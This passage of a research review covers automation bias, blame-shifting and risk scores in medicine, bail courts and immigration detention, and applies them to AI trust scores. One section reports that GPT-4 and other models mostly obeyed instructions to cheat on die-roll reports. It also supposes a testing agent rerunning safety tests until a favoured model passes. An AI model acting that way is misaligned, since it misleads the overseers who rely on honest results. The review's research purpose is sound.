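Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians saw unaltered recommendations, and the other half saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9 percent on average and the second 73.3 percent, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Because the second group's advice contained errors in only half the cases, the effect on each of those cases was probably larger, around 28 points if both groups did equally well on the rest.

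The physicians could have ignored the model, and they had practiced judging its output. But wrong information misleads people whatever its source, so the result could occur without any special tendency to trust machines. A physician would presumably also do worse after reading a mistaken note from a senior colleague than after reading a correct one, and the trial had no group that received the same errors from a human. It also had no group without advice, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit of good advice.

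*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023) found that radiologists looking for lung cancer on chest X-rays made more errors when the AI was wrong than the same radiologists made without AI. Without AI, they missed 2.7 percent of abnormal cases. When the AI wrongly reported no abnormality, they missed between 20.7 and 33.0 percent, depending on how the experiment handled the AI's results. False alarms rose from 51.4 percent without AI to more than 80 percent when the AI wrongly reported an abnormality.

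In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) showed 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point ten pictures of aircraft and gave them seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. The cadets then usually received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries who had done the same task in an earlier study. Cadets changed their answer 6.5 percent of the time after AI advice and 6.1 percent after human advice. The figures for the comparison group were 12.1 and 11.1 percent. The difference between AI and human advice was not statistically significant in either group, which supports the view that people respond more to the advice itself than to its source.

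Kahn and colleagues also tested something close to a trust score. They told participants either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" on the task or that its testing was still in progress. Cadets changed their answer 8.5 percent of the time with the tested adviser and 4.6 percent with the untested one, so one sentence about testing, with no results, nearly doubled their deference. The public hardly distinguished between the two advisers. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, and it is usually sensible to trust a tested system more. However, the researchers had chosen at random whether each recommendation was right, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, which the cadets couldn't have known.

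The cadets followed incorrect AI advice less often than the public did. On the easier pictures, where participants could check the answer themselves, the researchers estimate rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. Military training may explain the difference, but the study can't establish that, because people weren't randomly assigned to West Point and the two surveys were three years apart. Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. They may have distrusted the AI, or only been confident in their first answers.

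How much people defer also seems to depend on whether they have a reason to check. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own work, and the few that found some bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it. Experts can still show the bias, as the radiologists did. But an estimate from hurried online workers probably overstates how much a security engineer would defer on a product they will have to maintain.

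Automated advice can improve decisions overall despite some automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, reports that AI advice generally improved participants' performance, although in about 7 percent of cases it led them into errors they would probably have avoided alone. These errors were not more frequent under time pressure, but there may have been too few of them to detect an effect.

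The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed data labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work, or when they already had a favorable view of AI. In many companies an approver can accept a good grade with a signature but has to write a memo to challenge it, so the process may discourage corrections.

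### Combining a score with one's own judgment

A trust score usually contains some information and a good deal of noise, so the reader has to decide how much weight to give it. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, studied this decision with a risk score for criminal defendants. They trained a model on US court records to predict whether a defendant released before trial would be arrested again or miss a court date. The model used age, type of offense and three facts about the person's record, and was about as accurate as the tools American courts use.

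The participants were 554 online workers. Each read profiles of 25 defendants and estimated the risk of a violation, in steps of 10 percentage points. A randomly chosen group also saw the model's estimate. The researchers knew what each defendant had gone on to do and paid for accuracy by the formula

reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 30 percent earns 0.91 if the defendant keeps to the terms and 0.51 if not. The other measure in the table is the false positive rate, which counts high-risk predictions (with 50 percent as the threshold) for defendants who kept to the terms.

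| Who made the predictions | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

People who saw the score predicted better than those who didn't, gaining nearly 60 percent of the improvement they would have had by copying it. Only 24 percent of them did better than the score. On average, their predictions were 61 percent of the way from those of unaided people to the model's. For example, if unaided people put a defendant's risk at 30 percent and the model's estimate was 50 percent, people with the score would put it at about 42 percent.

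Participants could not tell whether the score deserved that weight. By chance, the model did much better on some sets of 25 defendants than on others, with average rewards from 0.69 to 0.91, but participants' ratings of its accuracy were unrelated to how well it had done. Those who were more confident in their own predictions performed worse. Participants did know roughly how much the score had influenced them. A company that asks its approvers how much they relied on a grade may therefore get a roughly accurate answer, but their opinion of the grade's quality may be of little use.

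These results make it harder to treat overrides as a sign of good judgment, because participants tended to make their predictions worse when they departed from the score. But the participants had almost nothing to add, since race and gender were the only facts in the profiles that the model had not used. A manager who overrides a trust score may know something the rater does not, such as which customer data the system can reach. Overrides based on such knowledge could well improve decisions, but Green and Chen's design can't test this.

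People also applied the same score unevenly. When the model's estimate was higher than people's unaided predictions, it had 26 percent more influence on predictions about black defendants than on those about white defendants. Participants also predicted a higher risk than the model did for 30 percent of black defendants and 22 percent of white ones, partly because they counted prior convictions that the model had already included. An approver could likewise count a vendor's past data breach twice if the grade already reflects it.

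### Words and numbers

Critics of numerical risk estimates worry that numbers make guesses look scientific. A 2007 US intelligence report gave no numerical ratings because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser quote it in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017) and test the concern on 407 national security officials, most of them military officers, and about 3,000 online workers.

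In the first experiment, participants read about a proposed action, such as a raid to free three hostages in Syria. Half saw the risks in words and half in numbers. For example, one group read that the hostages were "likely" to be in a certain compound, while the other read that the chance was 65 percent. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, their support for the action and for waiting until they had more information.

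Numbers made people more cautious. Online workers' average support fell by 0.45 points. Among 199 officials who saw only the hostage scenario, support for the raid fell from 5.33 to 4.52 and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. But among the other 208 officials, who saw three scenarios, support for action fell by only 0.10, which could easily be chance. The only reliable drop in that group came in the version of the hostage scenario that the 199 had seen, so the evidence that numbers make professionals more cautious comes largely from one scenario. The evidence against the critics is broader, since numbers did not consistently increase support for action in any scenario. Participants' confidence in their own decisions rose slightly with numbers, but not significantly.

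The caution may come partly from the way the researchers translated the words into numbers. In the hostage scenario, harm to civilians was "unlikely" in one version and had a 35 percent chance in the other. An earlier review of how people interpret such terms, which Friedman and colleagues mention, put "unlikely" at about 16 percent. Participants did see where each word stood on a scale, but readers of the numbers may still have pictured a more dangerous raid than readers of the words did. Readers of the numbers could also multiply the 65 percent chance that the hostages were there by the 80 percent chance of getting them out alive if they were, which gives a 52 percent chance of success. Few people would reach that figure from "likely" and "very likely".

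The second experiment tested people who produce the estimates. Participants judged the chances that 35 statements about world affairs were true, using either percentages or seven verbal categories. Officials who used numbers had error scores 14 percent worse than those who used words, mostly because they gave more extreme answers. Their estimates averaged 26 percentage points from an even chance, compared with 19 for the verbal group. The gap in error scores depends partly on how the words are converted into numbers, and other conversions reduced it to 6 to 8 percent. There was no significant gap among the better half of the participants.

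A much larger study casts doubt on whether using numbers causes overconfidence. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials were similarly overconfident whether they answered in words or numbers. Statements they thought 90 percent likely to be true were true 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. Ninety-six percent of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain throughout. Two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence. These were quick survey answers, not finished intelligence work, but a risk rating that a busy employee enters into a form may be a similar kind of judgment.

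The results for readers apply less directly to trust scores. A 65 percent chance of success implies a 35 percent chance of failure, which may be what made people hesitate. A trust score of 81 out of 100 isn't a probability, so it doesn't imply a 19 percent chance of failure. Friedman and colleagues' findings are therefore a reason to give managers estimated failure rates, but they don't show that a composite score would make managers equally careful.

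### Passing a decision to someone else

Theories of cover assume that observers blame people less for a bad outcome if someone else contributed to it, and that people know this and act on it. Bartling and Fischbacher tested both assumptions with students in Zurich in *Shifting the Blame* (2012). In each group of four, one player divided 20 points, either fairly, with 5 for everyone, or unfairly, with 9 each for the divider and a second player and 1 each for the other two. The divider could also let the second player choose, who gained just as much from the unfair split. One of the two disadvantaged players could then pay a point to take up to 7 points from the others.

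Dividers who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When they delegated and the second player chose the unfair split, the divider lost only 1.31 points and the second player lost 3.96. Only 17 percent of dividers delegated when nobody could punish, compared with 56 percent when punishment was possible. Delegating also had the highest expected return, at 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for a fair split and 4.73 for an unfair one. In a version with ten rounds, the share who delegated rose from 53 percent in the first half to 66 percent in the second, and the punishers continued to spare them.

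In another version, the divider could delegate only to a die that would choose the unfair split 40 percent of the time. Punishment fell from 4.64 points for a direct unfair choice to 2.98 when the die produced the same result, a 36 percent reduction, compared with 69 percent when the divider delegated to a person. If the pattern extends to scores, a grade from a well-known rating organization should protect a manager from blame more than a figure from an anonymous in-house tool would, because observers have someone else to blame. The comparison isn't exact, since a manager who consults a score still makes the decision. It fits better when company policy automatically approves any system with a B or higher.

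People may be blamed for an unfair outcome they had no power to prevent. Oexl and Grossman (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, let dividers delegate to someone who could choose only between two unfair outcomes. The dividers still received less punishment than if they had acted directly, and the intermediary received more. This supports the earlier worry about naming a junior employee as responsible for a system they have no power to refuse.

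Delegation can also let people avoid admitting to themselves what they want. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments, with 597 and 801 people, in which participants earned one cent per pip on the die rolls they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Among those who reported for themselves, 95 percent were honest. When people told a machine exactly what to report for each roll, about 75 percent asked for honest reports. The share was about 50 percent when they trained the machine by choosing a set of examples, and about 15 percent when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

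The last figure probably exaggerates the effect. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so a person who chose at random would have been classed as honest 14 percent of the time. But the main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues measured the reported rolls, so the direction of the effect is well supported.

When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, there was no evidence that they requested more cheating from machines than from humans. But about half of the human agents refused to cheat fully when asked, even though complying would have earned them more, while GPT-4 and the other models mostly complied. If an executive tells a team to get a favored model above the minimum score and doesn't say how, an employee might object to rerunning the tests until one comes out well, but an automated testing agent might do it unless its developers had specifically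 prohibited it. These experiments didn't involve manipulating safety tests, but the incentives are similar.

### Blame for following and overriding advice

Experiments with mock jurors come closer to a manager's position, since the person on trial received advice and then decided. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave American adults a story about a cancer patient harmed by her treatment. An AI system recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose of a drug, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how reasonable the decision was. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the study in 2023 with new American participants and added German participants.

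Both teams emphasize comparing physicians who accept a given recommendation with those who reject it, but the two groups also give patients different treatments. Comparing physicians who gave the same dose can isolate the protection that comes from the advice.

| US participants | AI recommended the dose given | AI recommended the other dose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, standard dose | 5.77 | 4.55 | 1.22 |
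| 2020, nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 3.87 | 1.22 |
| 2023, standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 | 0.42 |
| 2023, nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 4.74 | 0.42 |

Participants judged the same act, with the same harmful result, more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. This is what we would expect if AI advice gives people cover, though some of that protection may be deserved, because a juror can sensibly treat advice from an approved medical system as evidence that a dose was defensible. The protection was about a third as large in 2023 as in 2020. The German results are less uniform. For the nonstandard dose, the AI's support raised ratings by about 0.76 points among German physicians, whose colleagues advise German courts as experts, but had almost no effect among German laypeople.

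Automated advice may reduce or increase the blame someone receives for a mistake, depending on what the advice was. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to judge radiologists who had missed something on a scan. For a missed brain bleed, Garris (2025) reports in *Fault Lines* that 56 percent of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved, 50 percent when the AI also missed the bleed, and nearly 75 percent when the AI found it and the radiologist disagreed. Compared with the case without AI, rejecting a correct AI finding raised support for the patient about three times as much as a shared miss lowered it.

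This fits McLaughlin and Spiess's expectation that a warning increases people's caution more than a reassurance reduces it. For AI deployment, it suggests that a failing grade in the file would hurt a manager in court more than a passing grade would help.

When the AI had made the same mistake, telling participants how often its negative results were wrong further reduced the share siding with the patient, from half to a third. Bernstein thinks people otherwise imagine AI to be nearly perfect. Publishing a trust score's error rates could therefore help buyers judge the score and strengthen their defense if they rely on it and the system fails. This stronger defense isn't necessarily bad, since a manager who knew and weighed the error rate has a better claim to protection than one who saw only a grade.

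A radiologist's workflow also affects blame. In the follow-up study *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who rejected a correct AI warning. 74.7 percent sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already visible, compared with 52.9 percent when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (Penn State Health News, 2026) links the study to the earlier work by Bernstein's team.

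A company could copy this by having approvers write down their own assessment before they see the grade. A record of their independent judgment would probably be useful. But the patient in the story suffered the same injury either way, and the second reading changed only the blame. An organization that only wanted protection from blame could add a first assessment that nobody takes seriously.

Blame assigned to a machine may also end up with people who had little control over it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and a generative AI system. About a third of them put some blame on the AI. When told that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, they often moved that blame to the victim and the user. An organization that persuades people to blame its AI system may therefore benefit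 even where the law doesn't allow the system to be at fault.

### From one person in a laboratory to a committee

None of these experiments involved a committee deciding whether to approve a product based on a vendor's grade. Group discussion could correct one member's excessive trust, or it could lead everyone to agree with the first person who mentions the score. In his 2025 study, Friedman cites research by Kertzer and colleagues in which individual biases persisted in groups, and warns that groups can suppress dissent or push members toward more extreme views. Kahn and colleagues suggest team experiments because tests on individuals will miss errors that come from an organization's procedures. If the procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from whoever wrote them.

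Experiments also contain far more bad advice than most people meet at work. Half the altered set in Qazi and colleagues' trial was wrong. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. A manager who has seen 50 good grades, each followed by an uneventful deployment, may therefore check the next grade less carefully than a participant in an experiment would.

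*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) shows that if people defer more to an algorithm as they gain exposure to it, experiments that randomly decide in each case whether to show its advice can give biased estimates. Someone who sees the advice in half the cases gets only half as much exposure as someone who sees it in every case. Assigning some people to see every score and others to see none, over several months, would avoid this problem.

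The largest gap in this research is that experiments have mostly studied deference and blame separately. Qazi and colleagues' physicians faced no lawsuit if they followed bad advice, and the mock jurors judged decisions that fictional physicians had already made. Bartling and Fischbacher combined the two, but in a game about dividing points where nobody was uncertain about the harm. The random-score experiment described earlier could fill this gap if the participants were committees and half of them expected to answer to a review board for any failure. If a good grade that everyone knew to be meaningless raised approvals only among the committees expecting a review, they would probably be using the grade to protect themselves from blame.

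## Natural experiments with risk scores in courts and detention

American courts have used risk scores for criminal defendants since at least the 1970s, and their records provide the best field evidence on how officials respond to a score. These records include the score, the judge's decision and, for released defendants, whether they missed a court date or were arrested again. Legislatures and agencies change the rules on known dates, and the advice to judges often changes at a fixed score. Researchers can therefore take cases that judges would otherwise have treated much the same and compare those just before and after a rule change, or just above and below a cut-off.

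Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have offended if released, so the records lack that outcome. Similarly, nobody learns how a rejected AI system would have performed. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Because of it, researchers can more easily measure how a score changes decisions than whether it improves them.

### Kentucky's recommendation of June 2011

Courts usually introduce a risk score and advice on how to use it at the same time, so researchers cannot tell which one changed the decisions. Kentucky introduced them at different times, which allowed Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, to measure the effect of the advice alone.

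Within 24 hours of an arrest in Kentucky, a court employee interviewed the defendant, filled in a checklist and phoned a judge, who decided on bail in a few minutes. The checklist, which McKay (2025) reproduces in *Who decides?*, had 12 questions. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and a prior misdemeanor conviction added 2. A total of 0 to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The employee could tell the judge the risk level but not the points.

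In June 2011, a state law began recommending that judges set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how the points were calculated. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation only had to give the employee a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

About 90 percent of defendants scored low or moderate, yet judges had been releasing only about a third without money bail. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 points, instead of 14, would have matched the judges' existing practice. The recommendation therefore reflected how much risk the legislature would accept and added nothing to the prediction.

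Albright analyzed about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. One differences-in-differences comparison follows low- and moderate-risk cases before and after the law, using high-risk cases as a control. Lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points from 31 percent, an increase of about half. High-risk defendants did not benefit, which suggests that the increase did not come from crowded jails making judges more lenient in general.

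The other comparison includes only defendants near the cut-off. After the law, defendants just below 14 points were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. The recommendation accounts for only part of that gap, because the label also changed from high to moderate at the cut-off, and defendants above it more often had a felony conviction. Those differences also existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 percentage points attributable to the recommendation.

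There was one more complication. The law also made it compulsory to consider the risk level, which had been optional. If some judges had ignored the levels until then, part of the increase could come from hearing them for the first time. To estimate how many had, Albright turned to the line between low and moderate risk, where the advice was the same on both sides. Moving from moderate to low raised the rate of lenient bail by 7.9 points before the law and by 9.9 points after it. Dividing the first number by the second suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80 percent of cases. The corrected effect, in percentage points, is

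recommendation effect = 6.2 − 0.20 × (effect of the label "moderate" instead of "high")

The label effect can be at most 8.1 points, which puts the recommendation effect between 4.6 and 6.2 points.

| Cases compared | Lenient bail at baseline | Increase | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All low and moderate risk | 31% | 15 points | about 50% |
| Near the cut-off, uncorrected | 16% | 6.2 points | about 40% |
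| Near the cut-off, corrected | 16% | 4.6 to 6.2 points | 30–40% |
| Misdemeanors with a score of 0 | 66% | 15 points | 22% |

The 80 percent figure is the weakest part of this calculation because it relies on less than three months of data from before the law. If judges had used the levels in only half of cases, the same arithmetic would allow a recommendation effect of zero. The last row of the table is important because it doesn't depend on the 80 percent figure. The defendants in that row faced minor charges and had no risk points, so a judge learned almost nothing from hearing that they were "low risk". Judges still became much more lenient toward them once the law recommended leniency.

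### Cover and other explanations

Albright argues that the recommendation had its effect by reducing judges' liability. Judges have a reason to be harsh, because a crime by someone they released is a more visible mistake than a needless jailing. After June 2011, they could answer critics by pointing to the legislature. Albright cites reporting that after a bail reform in New York, judges there often said in court that the law had forced them to release people.

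A recommendation that only conveys the risk level should not change the decisions of a judge who already knew that level. But if the recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to the judge, lenient decisions should increase wherever it applies, and they did. We would expect this from McLaughlin and Spiess's model, in which going against advice carries its own penalty.

But court records don't measure fear of blame, and other explanations fit the same numbers. The levels only ranked defendants, so a judge who heard "moderate" didn't know whether that meant a 10 percent or a 40 percent chance of trouble. A recommendation to release such people may have told judges that the chance was fairly low. Some judges may have followed the legislature out of duty, and others may have agreed because it was quicker than giving a reason. Comparing judges who are about to face an election with judges who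 have just won one would help test for fear of blame, which should be stronger before the vote.

Kentucky's arrangement was also more open than risk laundering. The recommendation shielded judges from blame, but the blame moved to a legislature that had publicly chosen to accept more releases and that voters could hold responsible for the results.

### Judges who go back to their old ways

The effect in Kentucky faded. According to The Intercept (2020), Stevenson's 2018 study of the same law found that releases without posted bail rose 13 points in the first months, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by the start of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. Albright's data end in mid-2013, so her estimates describe only the first two years. Kentucky also changed its scoring tool at that point, which may account for some of the decline. Still, the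 decline counts somewhat against the liability explanation, because a recommendation from the legislature should protect judges as well in its fifth year as in its first. Judges may feel less protected after a few released defendants have made the news.

Virginia uses a risk tool in sentencing to identify people who could serve an alternative to prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter sentences to people with lower ones. But they detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. The 2019 version of the paper also reported that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

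The Virginia judges rejected 57 percent of the recommendations to divert someone from prison and 27 percent of the recommendations against it. They were more lenient toward younger defendants than the tool recommended, probably because youth raises the predicted risk of reoffending but many judges also see it as a reason for mercy. They also gave black defendants longer sentences than other defendants with the same score. An override can reflect either a legitimate aim that the score ignores or a prejudice, and the override rate alone doesn't show which.

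Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 23 judges and other court officials about a sentencing tool that Pennsylvania had introduced in 2020. Most of the judges ignored the tool. Some didn't know that their courtrooms were supposed to have it, and one had wondered how its recommendations would be delivered.

Distrust of algorithms was a secondary reason. Activists, lawyers and academics had persuaded the state's sentencing commission, after years of public hearings, to stop showing judges the risk scores. Judges instead received only a suggestion to order more information on low- and high-risk defendants, usually in a report that could take 60 days. Judges in many counties thought these reports contained little they couldn't learn by talking to the defendant. Over half of the judges Pruss interviewed wanted better data, such as which treatments work in drug cases.

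The legislature ordered the tool in 2010, and it took nearly a decade to develop. Pruss argues that it satisfies the order while giving a false impression that the state has done something about mass incarceration. This is close to the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described. A tool that nobody reads can still protect the institution that had to adopt it, though it can't do much to protect an individual judge.

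### Whether overrides improve on the score

Judges often override risk tools, so it matters a great deal whether they are right to. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied these overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city. A judge might override the algorithm to release fewer people overall, or because the judge thinks its assessment of a particular defendant is wrong. To isolate the second reason, the researchers compared the misconduct rate among defendants each judge released with the rate that would have resulted if the algorithm had released the same share of people. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could use the records of lenient judges to help estimate how the people jailed by stricter judges would have behaved if released.

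Of the 62 judges in the study, 90 percent did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent, without increasing the number of people released. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. The 10 percent who did better than the algorithm amount to only about six judges.

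The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also overreacted when a defendant in one of their other cases was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. They then jailed more low-risk people, with no detectable change in misconduct. An organization that wants to know whose overrides to trust will have to check how those overrides turned out, because Angelova and colleagues found little else that distinguished the better judges, except that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

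Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a risk tool in a randomized trial, which is stronger evidence than any comparison of cases before and after a date or on either side of a cut-off. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, random assignment determined whether the court official at a bail hearing saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA uses age, the current charge and criminal history to score the risks of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A second formula uses the scores to recommend either cash bail or a "signature bond", which requires no money.

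Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed 1,891 of these hearings. Officials made the same choice as the tool in 69.9 percent of cases when they didn't see its recommendation and in 75.5 percent when they did. So the recommendation changed some decisions, but officials who saw it still went against it about a quarter of the time. When officials and the tool disagreed, the tool's recommendation was usually harsher.

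The randomization also gets around the selective labels problem, because both groups of hearings should contain about the same share of people who would offend if released. If fewer of the people released in one group offend, the officials in that group must have set cash bail for more of the people who would have offended. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference, so the recommendations didn't make the decisions more accurate. Following the tool in every case would have made them less accurate for missed court dates and new violent crime, mostly because it would have imposed cash bail on people who didn't need it. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), likewise suggested that the recommendations were too severe unless a county considers missed court dates and new crimes very harmful.

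The trial's final results agree. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, the share given a signature bond fell from 58 to 45 percent when the official could see the tool. But 28 percent of all defendants in the PSA group committed a new crime, compared with 27 percent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Time in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change either.

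Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The tool may not have sorted people well, since those with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those with low scores. Bail may also have had little effect on behavior. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would act differently depending on the kind of bail they got. A third possible reason for the small measured effects on decisions is that the same officials used the tool in half of their hearings, so they could have learned which defendants it rated as risky and applied that in the other half.

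In *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that the county would provide the tool for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020, four years before the final report.

The algorithm did worse than the humans in the Dane County trial and better in the study by Angelova and colleagues, but these results need not conflict, because the studies used different algorithms in different places and tested different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well the algorithm ranked people by risk. The Dane County analysis tested complete recommendations, including the cut-off for cash bail. An algorithm that ranks people well can still make bad recommendations if its cut-off is badly chosen. Similarly, a company that buys a careful trust score can still make bad decisions if it picks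 the wrong minimum grade.

### How large the effects are overall

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review this literature and conclude that risk tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing. They find frequent overrides and no sign that judges rely on the tools too much. This is a useful corrective to laboratory studies of automation bias, because judges deciding real cases seem more likely to ignore a score than to obey it.

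Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion may still be a little too strong. They describe the reductions in incarceration in a meta-analysis of 22 studies as small, but the odds ratio was 0.63. If half of all defendants were incarcerated before a tool was introduced, that ratio would lower the share to 39 percent, which isn't a small change. A better reason to doubt the result is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also say their search was not exhaustive, and their references omit Albright's study and Hausman's work on immigration detention, which found two of the largest effects. The average effect of introducing a tool can be modest even if changing its recommendations has a large effect.

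### The immigration detention tool

A 2009 agency study recommended that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which detains immigrants in the US, adopt a risk tool to make decisions more uniform and reduce excessive detention, and ICE was using one nationwide by January 2013 (Koulish, 2018, *Immigration Detention in the Risk Classification Assessment Era*). Evans and Koulish, the first researchers to obtain the algorithm, concluded in *Manipulating Risk* (2020) that political preferences drove its recommendations, even though ICE presented them as assessments of flight risk and danger.

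Until June 5, 2017, ICE's risk assessment tool could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. That day, ICE removed the release option and cut referrals by two-thirds, after which the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions shortly before and after the change. Releases, including release on bond, fell from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent.

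Officers overrode the tool only slightly more often after it stopped distinguishing between people. If they had been using it as one source of information among several, the override rate should have risen much more. Before the change, when the tool could still recommend release, officers rejected that recommendation well over half the time but almost never rejected a recommendation to detain. After the change, supervisors became more likely to reverse an officer's decision to release someone against the tool's advice.

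Hausman cautions that he can't tell how much of the fall came from the recommendations and how much from the flight-risk scores, because ICE changed both on the same day. Albright could separate the two in Kentucky. Hausman's data contain no demographic information, so he can't say whether some groups lost more than others. ICE officers answer to supervisors, so the tool may have influenced them more than it would influence independent judges. The halving started from a low base and amounts to about 5 decisions in 100, similar in absolute terms to the effect at Kentucky's cut-off.

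Kentucky and ICE both changed decisions by changing recommendations, but they differ greatly in accountability. Kentucky's legislature passed a public law, while ICE changed its policy by editing software. Each ICE file still showed a risk assessment, a recommendation and an officer's decision, as if someone had weighed the individual case, when the agency had already ruled out recommending release. This closely resembles risk laundering, except that the score made detention look justified instead of making a danger look safe.

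Researchers could detect the change only because the tool's records were detailed. According to a court declaration published by NYCLU (2020), they include each person's risk levels, the tool's initial recommendation, the final decision and the date. A company that stores only the final grade for each AI system couldn't reconstruct a similar change in its own rules.

### What carries over to AI deployment

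The Kentucky result probably applies best to trust scores. Judges who already knew the risk levels changed their decisions when someone in authority told them which levels were acceptable. Similarly, a company that has circulated trust scores for a year and then announces that a B is good enough should expect more approvals of B-rated systems, even though nobody has learned anything new about them. Whoever chose that cut-off shares in making every later decision that uses it.

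The people who approve AI systems resemble ICE officers more than judges, because they have managers who can overrule them or hold a refusal against them. A score may therefore influence these employees more than the modest effects on independent judges suggest. The evidence for this comes from one agency and one policy change, so it is suggestive at best.

Findings about the quality of overrides are much harder to apply to trust scores. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm that predicted a specific event, in a setting where researchers can check such predictions against many outcomes. One review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite reports AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for pretrial tools. AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a random person who goes on to offend than to a random person who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The tools' accuracy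 is mediocre, but courts at least know what it is. A security engineer who overrides a trust score that nobody has checked against real failures may well be right, and the 90 percent figure from bail courts is no reason to think otherwise.

The other big difference is that bail judges get more feedback than deployers. A bail judge decides many similar cases and hears about many of the failures within months. A deployer might approve a few dozen systems a year, each built for a different job, and the underlying models may change before anyone knows how they performed. If a trust score cut a company's failure rate from 8 percent to 4 percent, the company would need about 550 deployments with the score and 550 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual level of statistical significance. Hardly any company could run this test alone, but an industry group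 that pooled its members' records might be able to.

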